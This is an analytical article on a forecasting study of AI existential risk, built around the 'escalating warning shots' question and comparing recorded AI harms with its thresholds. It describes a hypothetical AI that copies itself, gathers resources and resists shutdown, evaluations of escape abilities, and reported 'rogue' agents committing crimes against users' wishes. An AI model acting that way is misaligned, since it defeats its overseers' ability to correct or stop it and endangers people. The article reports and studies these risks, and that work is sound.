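# Escalating warning shots: AI-caused disasters of growing size as a signal of risk and a prompt for policy

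## The dispute behind the question

Escalating warning shots are two disasters caused by artificial intelligence (AI) within three years of each other, with the second passing a threshold ten times as high as the first. In the spring of 2023, researchers asked 22 people how likely such a pair was by 2030, and how much it would change their estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins civilization. Those who thought such a catastrophe very unlikely put the chance of the pair at roughly one in 400, but said the pair would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe about thirteenfold.

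The question comes from a 2023 project of the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs forecasting tournaments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) sets out the results, and an article in the journal *Risk Analysis* followed in December 2025. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 until 2100, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already noted that in this field feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The project team therefore looked for early signals, meaning events observable by 2030 that would be informative about the decades after.

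A warning shot is ordinarily a shot aimed to miss, so that whoever sees it changes course. In the debate over AI risk, the phrase means a harmful event caused by AI, well short of catastrophe, that gives evidence of greater danger to come. Such an event can raise or lower estimates of risk, because it reveals a danger but may also frighten people into dealing with it. One participant in the project, a skeptic under the alias Blake, made both points in a single forum post. A moderator had described an AI system that is told to book a dinner table and starts copying itself, gathering resources and resisting shutdown. Blake replied that such a limited warning shot could lower the risk if it caused enough alarm. Proof of real physical harm would still make Blake slightly more worried, and more so if the harm continued or grew.

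The disagreement was a year old by then. From June to October 2022 the institute had run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together specialists in various dangers to humanity and superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The median AI expert gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of causing human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Some of that gap came from the experts' greater pessimism in general. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 20% and the median superforecaster put it at 9%, a ratio of about two, compared with more than five for AI alone.

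Neither side had persuaded the other much, although both had incentives to try. Some readers blamed the format. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that they couldn't absorb them in a few months while also discussing a dozen other questions. The 2023 project was partly a response to that complaint, and gave fewer people more time to discuss a single subject.

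### Eight weeks of argument

The institute recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people it called concerned. The skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the 2022 tournament and had argued their forecasts well. For the concerned group, the institute wanted AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom it expected to put the chance above 10%. It started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the project, and then searched more widely. Because the institute chose the two groups for their disagreement, their median forecasts don't represent experts or forecasters in general.

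The work ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Skeptics had extra reading, including a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and most attended question sessions with AI risk specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other camp. The two summarized each other's views, then tried to think of questions whose answers might change their minds. Between calls, participants argued on a private forum.

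The main dispute was over whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined that as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which either the world economy produces less than $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or fewer than a million people are alive, for at least a million continuous years starting before 2100. World output in 2019 was about $85 trillion in 2015 dollars. An AI disaster that killed most people would not meet this definition if the survivors rebuilt. When the organizers asked separately about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median skeptic's answer rose to 1% and the median concerned participant's to 32%, so the strict definition explains some of the gap between the camps, but not most of it.

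| Chance of AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Range at start | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The two groups' median forecasts moved slightly closer over two months of discussion, but the discussion may have caused little of that change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three of them cited either officials' and the public's reactions to AI that spring, just after OpenAI had released its language model GPT-4, or the regulation they now expected. Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, and the skeptics' average fell even though their median rose.

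Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the stalemate. In a closing survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written for itself. The exercise was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree settle in advance what evidence should change their minds, then look for it together. It is not rare for opponents to finish one roughly where they began. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a 2025 study of scholars who had tried the format, found that about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they had not, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify either way.

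The two camps disagreed about what counts as good evidence. Concerned participants gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps: a capable AI will probably acquire goals its makers did not intend, most goals are easier to reach with more resources and no interference, and humans are in the way. Skeptics replied that long arguments about the future usually fail somewhere, and that this one had few real cases behind it. After the Forecasting Research Institute posted a summary in March 2024, readers took up the same point. One suggested that the concerned camp relies on theory because it predicts a break with history, so history cannot supply its examples. Another accepted this explanation but denied that it helps the camp's case, writing that an argument that fails to persuade a group of proven forecasters is probably not good enough to overcome the general record of such arguments.

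That second reply is weaker than it looks, because the forecasters earned their record mostly on geopolitical questions that closed within two years. In one comparison of superforecasters with other entrants, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over the span they asked about. The superforecasters' doubts deserve some weight, but it is hard to know how much of their skill carries over to forecasts for 2100.

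### Questions that would change minds

The researchers looked for events that might settle the dispute if argument could not. To find them, they used conditional probability, the chance of one thing given that another is true.

Suppose a driver thinks an old car has a 30% chance of failing its annual inspection. The driver puts the chance at 60% if the brakes are worn and 10% if they are sound, which are conditional probabilities. The driver also thinks there is a 40% chance that the brakes are worn, which is consistent with the overall estimate because 40% of 60% plus 60% of 10% is 30%. The state of the brakes is a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of a larger question. A cracked frame would make failure certain, but the driver gives it only one chance in a thousand, so learning that the frame is fine lowers the 30% by less than a tenth of a point. Rosenberg and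 colleagues call an event like this a red flag, meaning that it would be alarming if it happened, however unlikely it is. They note that people often use "crux" for both. In their own search, they wanted questions that would teach people the most on average, taking into account how likely each answer was.

Written out, with U for the large question and C for the smaller one, the rule is

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

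where the upright bar means "given". Participants supplied P(U), P(C) and P(U | C), and the researchers worked out the last term. A person who starts at 20%, gives some event a 35% chance, and would rise to 28% if it happened must therefore fall to 15.7% if it does not. Good news has to balance bad news in advance.

Under this rule, a skeptic at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever rising to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Such a skeptic must therefore consider any event that would greatly raise their estimate unlikely. But the rule does not explain all of the skeptics' doubt about escalating warning shots. It allows a probability of up to one in 13 for an event that would raise their estimate thirteenfold, and the skeptics gave it one in 400. The rest of their doubt comes from their beliefs about AI and people.

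Conditional forecasts are easily misread as claims about causes. If a government passed strict AI rules by 2030, for example, the rules might make the world safer, but their passage might also mean that something frightening had happened first. A forecaster could be more worried in that case without believing that the rules do harm. Judging by their written reasons, most participants considered everything an event would tell them about the world of 2030. Their answers therefore combine what a disaster would reveal with how people would respond to it.

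Participants and staff proposed about 250 ideas. Every two weeks, the team turned about 11 of the most promising into proper questions and collected "flash" forecasts, which took about ten minutes each. Four questions, including the one on escalating warning shots, went on to in-depth forecasts, which took about an hour.

Many of the obvious candidates turned out to be useless as cruxes. The median participant in either group would not have changed their forecast at all if economic growth in the United States sped up by 2030, or if a federal rule required developers to test AI systems before release. Progress in mathematics would also have mattered little. One question was whether an AI system would solve one of a short list of famous open problems, including the Millennium Prize problems, by 2030. The median skeptic gave that a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. The skeptics'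 median estimate of catastrophe was 0.12% with such a solution and 0.10% without, and the concerned group's median was slightly lower with one.

The question expected to narrow the disagreement most was whether an independent evaluator such as METR, then called ARC Evals, would find that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. Learning the answer was expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of the narrowing would come from the concerned side becoming less worried if evaluators found no such abilities. Skeptics would become much more worried if evaluators did find them, but the median skeptic put the chance of that at 1%.

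### What the skeptics believe

Few of the skeptics doubt that AI will become powerful. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, compared with 88% in the concerned group. The skeptics gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being; the concerned group gave 40%. The two groups disagree far more about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

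The skeptics' figure for this century is low in large part because they think AI is unlikely to do great harm by 2030 and that society would respond well to early signs of harm.

People who expect little harm by 2030 think change will be slow. They reason that new technology takes years to spread, that robots lag behind software, and that many separate things must go wrong before a machine can hurt people on a large scale. Several skeptics also trusted society to respond, arguing that people would restrain or shut down AI systems that began to cause serious trouble. Blake credited humanity with a stronger instinct for self-preservation than the concerned group allowed. Some in the concerned group thought this too generous. One of them, under the alias Teshi, complained that leading laboratories were already leaving out straightforward safety measures, and others expected commercial and international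 rivalry to make caution harder as the stakes rose. Still, three members of the concerned group had cut their estimates that spring because of political attention or the prospect of regulation, neither of which had required a disaster.

A single AI disaster before 2030 would be strong evidence against the expectation that AI will do little harm. It would be much weaker evidence about society's response, since governments and developers might learn from it and prevent the next one. If a far larger disaster followed within three years, it would weaken the hope that they would learn, and Rosenberg and colleagues judge that the skeptics would then have been wrong about both the harm and the response.

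## What counts as an escalating sequence

Rosenberg and colleagues count a sequence as escalating if AI causes a disaster that passes a lower threshold and then, within three years, one that passes a higher threshold, both by 2030. A disaster passes the lower threshold if it kills at least 10,000 people, or if it does at least $1 billion of damage within three days. It passes the higher one if it kills at least 100,000, or if it does at least $10 billion of damage within three days. Both damage figures are in 2023 dollars. A "series of related events" can take the place of a single event at either threshold.

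Most of the rules about what AI must have caused and what kind of damage counts come from two notes that the organizers added to the in-depth version of the question on May 10 and May 16, 2023. The flash version had no such notes, so people making a ten-minute forecast had to decide those points themselves.

### When AI is the cause

In the note of May 10, the organizers said they meant harm that AI does while acting autonomously, or harm that would have been impossible without major advances in AI. They excluded AI drones in the war in Ukraine because similar violence could plausibly have happened without the technology. A terrorist attack would qualify if AI let the terrorist build a much more dangerous biological weapon. The definition therefore covers people's misuse of AI that follows instructions, as well as AI that nobody controls.

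A panel of researchers employed by Open Philanthropy in 2023 makes the final decision. More than 80% of them must believe that the event would not have passed its threshold without developments in AI after 2022.

To apply this test, panelists have to ask what would have happened without AI. The armies in Ukraine would have used other weapons. The terrorist would have had a weaker weapon, or none. When AI acts alone, the test is usually easy to pass, because without the AI there would have been no attacker. The test is harder to apply to people who already do a lot of damage and use AI to do more. Suppose a criminal group does $12 billion of damage with the help of new AI tools. AI caused the event to pass the higher threshold if the panel thinks the group would have done $9 billion of damage with the tools of 2022, but not if it thinks the group would have done $11 billion.

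Blake, the skeptic who worried about harms that continue or grow, read this kind of test broadly. The organizers' question about AI killing 60% of humanity used much the same wording, and Blake wrote that a nuclear war would probably count there if AI had shifted the balance of power in a way that led to it. Blake also expected AI to be so widespread by 2100 that it would be a major component of almost any disaster on that scale other than an asteroid strike. This is less of a problem for a question that closes around 2030, but it will still arise whenever AI is one of several things that went wrong.

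The 80% requirement discourages broad readings of what counts as an AI disaster. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the panel's make-up only for their main question, on existential catastrophe. Half of that panel's members study global health and well-being, and half study long-run risks to humanity. If the same mix applies here, a unanimous half would still need more than 60% of the other half to agree, so people who already expect AI disasters could not declare one by themselves. The drawback is that an event will fail the test whenever its cause stays unclear, as it might after an outbreak whose origin nobody can establish.

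*AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that Open Philanthropy also commissioned, proposes a "resolution council" that would use its best judgment to settle questions no data source can. If the council chose whichever answer it thought likelier, it would blame AI for more disasters than a panel that needs 80% agreement, but it would also wrongly blame AI more often.

### Gaps in the wording

Rosenberg and colleagues plainly meant two disasters, since they summarize the question elsewhere as being about "two separate events". But the question's full text contains no word like "separate" or "another", so a literal reading of the definition might let one disaster satisfy both conditions. A disaster that does $10 billion of damage has also done $1 billion, and a single event automatically meets the three-year limit.

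The text also doesn't require the larger disaster to come later. "Within three years of" can mean before or after, so a $12 billion disaster in 2027 followed by a $2 billion disaster in 2029 would count. The question's name suggests that the smaller disaster should come first, and a sensible panel would probably require that.

The later disaster need not do ten times as much harm as the earlier one, because only the thresholds are ten times apart. Damage of $9.9 billion followed by damage of $10 billion would count as escalation. So would $50 billion followed by $12 billion, because each disaster meets its threshold. Either deaths or damage can meet each threshold, so 90,000 deaths followed by a $10 billion cyberattack that hurts nobody would also count. A ninetyfold rise from $100 million to $9 billion would not.

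The three-day limit probably applies only to damage, because in the text it follows the dollar figure, while deaths have their own clause. The bioweapon example supports this reading, since a disease can take weeks to spread and kill. If the limit covered deaths, an outbreak that killed 100,000 people over a year might never qualify. For economic harm, it is less clear what has to happen within the three days. An earthquake knocks buildings down in a minute, but its victims pay for repairs over years. The organizers presumably meant to count all of that cost, but one could also read the limit as covering only losses in the first three days.

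If deaths have no time limit, a "series of related events" could be very long. Suppose a flawed AI system gives dangerous advice in thousands of hospitals and a few patients die at each of them over several years. The deaths have a common cause and could add up to 10,000. The organizers don't say whether sharing a cause, an attacker or a piece of software makes events related. A broad reading of "related" makes each threshold easier to reach, but it can also combine two events that would otherwise count as a pair. If one gang uses the same AI tool for a $2 billion attack and an $11 billion attack a year later, a panel might treat both as a single series and still require another event.

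The organizers wrote only "by 2030" for this question, which could mean the start or the end of that year. They wrote December 31, 2030 for their questions on AI regulation and METR's evaluations, but January 1, 2030 for one on robotics. The best guide is their question on economic growth, which specifies that "by 2070" includes the year 2070, so the end of 2030 seems the better guess. As of December 2026, that would leave about four years for both disasters to occur, rather than about three.

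Most of these gaps would matter only in unusual cases. The choice between deaths and damage matters much more, because a sequence can qualify more easily on damage than on deaths.

### Deaths and dollars

When governments decide how much to spend on safety, they compare deaths with money using the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,320 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.2 million to prevent, on average, one death. The US Department of Transportation uses that value for 2023 and $14.2 million for 2025. The question is set in 2023 dollars, so 10,000 deaths are equivalent to a loss of $132 billion, but $1 billion in damage qualifies in their place.

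| Threshold | Deaths | Value of those deaths | Damage that also qualifies | Deaths equal in value to that damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold of the pair | 10,000 | $132 billion | $1 billion | 76 |
| Higher threshold of the pair | 100,000 | $1.32 trillion | $10 billion | 758 |
| Single-event question | More than 10,000 | $132 billion | More than $10 billion | 758 |

The values are American, and many countries would use lower ones. But even at a tenth of the American value, the deaths in each half of the pair would be worth 13 times as much as the damage. Some lawmakers' definitions of catastrophic harm from AI put $1 billion in damage alongside far fewer deaths.

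Past disasters also suggest that the damage threshold is much easier to reach than the death threshold. The organizers explained in the note of May 16 that they meant economic damage of the sort listed in a public list of disasters by cost. More than 100 disasters now on that list cost at least $10 billion, before adjusting for inflation, and only four of those have a listed toll of 100,000 deaths or more. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 killed 11 people and cost at least $60 billion. Cyclone Nargis killed about 138,000 people in 2008, mostly in Myanmar, and cost about $13 billion. The 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and Canada, which is closer to what a failure of automated systems might do, cost about $6 billion, enough to pass the lower threshold comfortably.

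The same note excludes financial losses such as a fall in a company's market value. Without that exclusion the question would have been close to meaningless, since a 1% fall in the shares of a $1 trillion company wipes out $10 billion. It is less clear how the note applies to stolen money, because theft transfers wealth and may destroy very little.

Two cyberattacks that killed nobody could therefore be enough for a yes answer. Readers of the study could easily miss this, because Rosenberg and colleagues twice summarize the question as being about AI killing large and increasing numbers of people. The participants saw the full text, but they may also have been thinking of deaths.

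This affects how to interpret the skeptics' thirteenfold rise. Their forecast of about 1.3% after an escalating pair should be an average over every kind of pair they thought possible, weighted by likelihood. For example, a skeptic might expect nine in ten such pairs to involve damage alone, and might raise their forecast to only 0.5% after one of those. To average 1.3%, they would have to raise it to 8.5% after a deadly pair. But if the skeptics were picturing mass deaths when they answered, the 1.3% is their forecast after a deadly pair, and we can infer little from it about how they would react to two expensive cyberattacks.

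Some evidence suggests that expensive cyberattacks would not alarm the skeptics much. One flash question had two conditions: at least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks before 2030 would rely on AI, and a cybersecurity breach would kill or injure at least 100 people. Of the ten skeptics who answered, six said that meeting both conditions would not change their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe, and four said it would raise it. By contrast, eight of the 11 skeptics would have become more worried after an escalating pair. The comparison is loose, because the cyberattack question set no minimum for the damage and the breach that hurt people did not have to involve AI. Still, the answers are a reason to doubt that a pair without deaths would raise the skeptics' estimates thirteenfold.

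Participants in the study also answered a question about a single warning shot, shown in the last row of the table. They forecast whether, by 2030, an AI system would cause more than 10,000 deaths or more than $10 billion of damage within three days. The death threshold is the lower of the two used for the pair, while the damage threshold is the higher. A pair that qualifies through damage would therefore nearly always satisfy the single-event question too, and adds only another disaster of at least $1 billion within three years. A pair that qualifies through deaths adds much more, because one of the disasters must kill ten times as many people as the single-event question requires. If one disaster could satisfy both halves of the pair, $11 billion of damage would be enough for a yes to both questions, and the pair would add nothing to the single-event question.

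### Two cyberattacks from 2017

Two cyberattacks in 2017 nearly formed an escalating sequence of this kind, but neither involved AI. WannaCry began on May 12. It locked the files on more than 200,000 computers, demanded payment to release them and disrupted hospitals in Britain. NotPetya began in Ukraine on June 27 and spread through the networks of multinational companies. It also demanded a ransom, but its victims could not recover their files by paying.

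The usual estimates are $4 billion to $8 billion for WannaCry and about $10 billion for NotPetya. These figures are rough and unaudited, so they can illustrate how the rules work but cannot settle whether the attacks would have qualified.

Suppose AI had caused both attacks and the estimates are right. In 2023 dollars, WannaCry cost between about $5 billion and just under $10 billion, which is above the lower threshold but below the higher one. NotPetya came 46 days later and cost about $12.4 billion, which is above the higher threshold. On a straightforward reading, the answer would have been yes at that point, based on financial damage alone.

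The three-day limit could change that answer. Both attacks spread mostly within a day or so, but companies spent weeks rebuilding their systems and lost production and sales in the meantime. NotPetya qualifies if only the attack has to last less than three days, but probably not if the losses themselves have to fall within that time. It is also unclear how many of the lost sales count as economic damage, because customers who could not buy from one of NotPetya's victims may have bought from a competitor. In that case, the victim lost money but the economy as a whole lost much less.

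It is also debatable whether WannaCry and NotPetya were separate events. Both attacks exploited the same weakness in Microsoft Windows, using a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency, so a panel that looked at the tool might call them a single series. If it looked at the attackers instead, it would count them separately, because the United States and its allies blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya. Classifying them by attacker seems more sensible, since two governments had made separate decisions to attack.

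If criminals repeated NotPetya in 2028 with the help of AI, the panel might decide, as with the drones in Ukraine, that similar harm could have happened anyway, because people carried out the original attack without modern AI. The new attack would count if AI had pushed the damage past the threshold, or if an AI system had launched it on its own. So although the damage thresholds are easier to reach than the death thresholds, the causation test may be harder to pass for damage. It would be harder to argue that terrorists could have killed 100,000 people with a biological weapon without AI, because no terrorist has ever done anything like it.

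This may partly explain why the skeptics thought the pair so unlikely. A forecaster could expect several cyberattacks on the scale of NotPetya by 2030, with AI playing a part in all of them, and still doubt that more than 80% of a panel would say AI had made the difference.

### A version limited to deaths

A stricter question would match the short description better. It might read, "By December 31, 2030, will AI have caused two separate events, the earlier killing at least 10,000 people and the later killing at least 100,000 and more than the earlier one?" The later event would have to start within three years of the earlier one's start, and each death toll would include deaths within a year of that event's start. The panel and its 80% rule could stay the same.

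This version would exclude cyberattacks that cause no deaths or injuries, and pairs in which the harm shrinks. The panel also wouldn't have to add up repair costs and lost sales. If someone said that a qualifying pair would raise their estimate thirteenfold, others would know what kind of disaster they meant and could ask whether that reaction made sense.

But a yes would be even less likely with a deaths-only version, and skeptics already stood to learn little on average from the original question because they were nearly certain the answer would be no. A deaths-only version would also exclude disasters that ought to worry people. An AI system might shut down a continent's electricity grid, cause $200 billion of damage and kill 3,000 people without the event qualifying. Deaths can also be hard to attribute. After an outbreak, investigators may know roughly how many people died long before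 they know whether anyone engineered the disease, or what help AI gave.

A proposed question on the forecasting site Metaculus, whose title begins *Will a rogue Artificial Intelligence system, acting autonomously*, also counts only deaths. It has five thresholds, from 100 deaths to 1 million, and a deadline of 2050. The site listed it as awaiting moderators' approval, and it had no forecasts. Counting only deaths caused by AI acting autonomously makes the question a better test of whether people can control AI, but it excludes attacks by terrorists with AI-designed weapons. Because the question doesn't require two events, it also can't distinguish a single terrible accident from a series of worsening ones.

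Its lowest thresholds suggest a more useful version of the stricter question, which would ask about an event that kills at least 100 people, followed within three years by one that kills at least 1,000. The thresholds would still be ten times apart but much closer to the harms recorded so far. A yes would be more likely, so a forecaster would learn more from a no. But ordinary industrial accidents have killed more than 1,000 people, and a skeptic could accept that AI had caused an accident that large without thinking that humanity was in greater danger.

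## Recorded AI harms measured against the thresholds

Outside war, the deaths blamed on AI so far have come a few at a time. The worst publicly reported case as of December 2026 is a shooting that killed eight people, while the first disaster in an escalating pair must cause 10,000 deaths. Armies also use AI to guide drones and choose targets, and far more people may have died that way. But the rule that excluded AI drones in Ukraine would also exclude most of these deaths. Recorded damage seems closer to its threshold, though the data on it are much poorer.

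### Cars with driver assistance

The most systematic official record covers driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required carmakers to report crashes involving these systems under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Carmakers must report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash injured or killed someone or left a vehicle needing a tow.

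Tesla, whose systems are called Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), files about 85% of these reports. It had reported nearly 4,000 crashes by September 2026, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). In April, The Dawn Project (2026), a group that campaigns against Tesla's software, cited NHTSA data showing 3,069 crashes and 59 deaths. In October, the unofficial website Tesla Death listed more deaths, with 104 involving Autopilot and six involving FSD. Its records of Tesla accidents go back to 2013 and rely heavily on news stories.

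These counts overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) found four fatal crashes among the 236 that Tesla reported for July 2026. Tesla Death also lists four fatal crashes that month as involving Autopilot, probably the same ones. Together they killed six people.

Tesla blacks out the description of the crash and the software version in nearly all its reports. Lambert uses the remaining details, such as the city, month, vehicle and time, to look for a matching fatal accident in the local news. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported three more matches. A new match adds a name and a place to a death already in the federal data, so it does not mean that more people are dying.

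The reports also don't establish that the software caused the crash. They would include a crash in which a drunk driver rear-ended a Tesla on Autopilot. But a letter from Senator Markey's office (2026) points out that a crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, so some of the worst crashes may be missing from the company's automatic records.

Most of these deaths would probably fail the study's causation test, which requires the panel to believe that the harm depended on AI developments after 2022. Autopilot dates from 2015. Deaths involving recent versions of FSD are more likely to pass, but the panel would still have to consider what would have happened with a person driving. A system that crashed half as often as people do would save many lives and still have many fatal crashes.

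### Chatbots, suicide and violence

Relatives, police or prosecutors have publicly linked about 40 deaths to chatbots since March 2023. About 16 were suicides. About 20 others happened in violent attacks, counting attackers who killed themselves. The rest include an overdose and a fatal seizure.

Chatbots may have contributed to more or fewer deaths than the recorded number. Families may not know about the conversations. One American couple learned five months after their daughter's suicide that she had spent months confiding in ChatGPT. On the other hand, so many people use chatbots that some who die by suicide will have talked to one beforehand, whether or not it influenced them.

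Much of the evidence on causation comes from lawsuits, in which the two sides interpret the same conversations very differently. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, accuse ChatGPT of acting as his "suicide coach". OpenAI replied that he had shown risk factors long before he began using it and had broken its terms of use, according to PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny*. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that the family of Habib, who died in April 2026, says police identified long philosophical discussions with AI as a contributing factor.

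The study's panel would have to believe that the person would not have died without recent AI, so a contributing factor is not enough. The chatbot cases meet the condition on dates more easily than Autopilot does, because OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and has replaced the model behind it several times.

AI's contribution to violence is harder to establish. Before a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people, the accused gunman asked ChatGPT about weapons and timing. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that one victim's widow has sued, arguing that the chatbot failed to infer the threat from his questions or that OpenAI never designed it to recognize one. People planned shootings long before chatbots existed, so the panel would need to decide whether this attacker learned anything that he could not easily have found elsewhere.

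The February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which killed eight people, has an even weaker connection with AI. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier over posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the authorities, and the company's leaders decided not to. The main complaint is that OpenAI did not warn the authorities. Without the chatbot, OpenAI would have had nothing to report, and the attack might well have happened anyway.

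The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of deaths. Plaintiffs filed 13 complaints against OpenAI on October 13 and 14, 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general who share lawyers, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that large passages in them are identical. Of the five private suits, one is about children's data. Another comes from a man who says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him; prosecutors had dropped their case against her for lack of evidence. Tech Justice Law (2026) represents the plaintiffs in the other three, and its statement describes one death, Habib's, and harm to the others' mental health.

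### Damage

Damage is harder to add up than deaths, because victims often keep their losses private and may not know what part AI played. One legal claim already exceeds $1 billion. *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns* (Konnath, 2026) reports that Oregon's attorney general sued OpenAI for $2 billion in November 2026, accusing it of endangering children and lying to parents. But the $2 billion is the amount the state is seeking, not a measured loss, let alone one that occurred within three days.

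A fraud in Hong Kong in early 2024 gives a firmer figure. An employee of the engineering company Arup sent about $25 million to criminals who had used AI to imitate the employee's colleagues on a video call. A panel might well accept that the fraud depended on recent AI, but it might not count stolen money as economic damage. Other AI-assisted crimes may have cost more without anyone publishing an estimate.

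Ordinary software has caused much larger losses. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion. The outage, which AI did not cause, shows that a single mistake in widely used software can do billions of dollars of damage in a day or two. If an AI agent released a similar update without anyone's approval, the event could pass both the lower damage threshold and the causation test.

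In their suits against OpenAI, the states also warn of "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes against their users' wishes. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and that Iowa makes a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Whether such an attack met a threshold would depend mainly on how much damage it did.

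### The distance to the first threshold

The table compares these harms with the lower threshold but does not yet apply the causation test. The last column gives the number of tenfold increases each harm would need to reach that threshold.

| Recorded harm | Size | Lower threshold | Threshold divided by size | Tenfold increases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge shooting, February 2026 | 8 deaths | 10,000 deaths | 1,250 | 3.1 |
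| Crash in Maryland marked as Autopilot, July 2026 | 3 deaths | 10,000 deaths | 3,333 | 3.5 |
| All deaths publicly connected with chatbots | About 40 | 10,000 deaths | 250 | 2.4 |
| Deaths in Tesla crashes cited by The Dawn Project | 59 | 10,000 deaths | 169 | 2.2 |
| Autopilot and FSD deaths listed by Tesla Death | 110 | 10,000 deaths | 91 | 2.0 |
| Arup fraud, 2024 | $25 million | $1 billion | 40 | 1.6 |

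A single incident would have to be more than 1,000 times as deadly as any of these to reach the threshold for deaths. Adding up all deaths of one kind lowers that ratio to between about 90 and 250, so the totals would fall short even if the true numbers were ten times the recorded ones. The gap for damage is much smaller, but it depends on one theft that might not count.

Adding up separate deaths also assumes that a panel would treat them as one "series of related events". Roughly 40,000 people die on American roads each year, four times the lower threshold, but few people would call those deaths a single event. To treat driver-assistance deaths as a series, a panel would probably want a common cause, such as a fault in one version of the software. Tesla redacts the software version in its reports, so outsiders cannot tell which crashes might share a fault.

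Deaths connected with chatbots are even more scattered, since they involve products from at least six companies. The deaths most likely to count as a series are probably those connected with GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI launched in May 2024. Plaintiffs allege that the company compressed months of planned safety tests into a week to launch before a rival Google product. By June 2026 at least 18 related suits against OpenAI were part of a coordinated proceeding in California, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. If the courts find that one defect contributed to many deaths, a panel could reasonably call those deaths related, but there would still have to be thousands of them. If they accumulated slowly, it would also be unclear when the three years for the second disaster should begin.

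### Counting reports

Databases of AI incidents show a much steeper trend than the deaths do. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public, mostly news stories, which its editors review and group by event. By 2025 it held more than 1,000 cases in which AI had caused or nearly caused harm, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025). That paper places biased hiring decisions and leaks of personal data in the same class of harm as car crashes. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that uses software to find and sort news articles from around the world. It covers both incidents, in which AI caused harm, and hazards, in which it could have.

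Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, analyzed data from the OECD's incident monitor from January 2018 to October 2024. The monitor recorded about 20 cases a month in 2018 and more than 500 by late 2023, with a peak of 844 in early 2024, about forty times the 2018 rate. Few of the cases involve a death. Even if each case had killed one person, it would have taken almost a year at the peak rate to reach 10,000 deaths.

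Part of the rise may reflect changes in news coverage. After ChatGPT became famous, editors had more reason to run stories about AI, and to mention AI in stories they would have run anyway. A single case can also produce several rounds of coverage. Habib died in April 2026 and his parents sued in October, so software that sorts articles might record two events. It might also count the eight nearly identical state lawsuits as eight incidents or as one.

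Wider use of AI also raises the incident count. If ten times as many people use a product and each faces half the risk, the number of incidents rises fivefold even though the product is safer. NHTSA does not require carmakers to report how many miles their systems drive, and it warns that its crash data are not adjusted for mileage. Lambert, a critic of Tesla's secrecy, accepts that the company's systems probably drive more miles than any competitor's, so a higher number of crashes does not necessarily mean they are worse.

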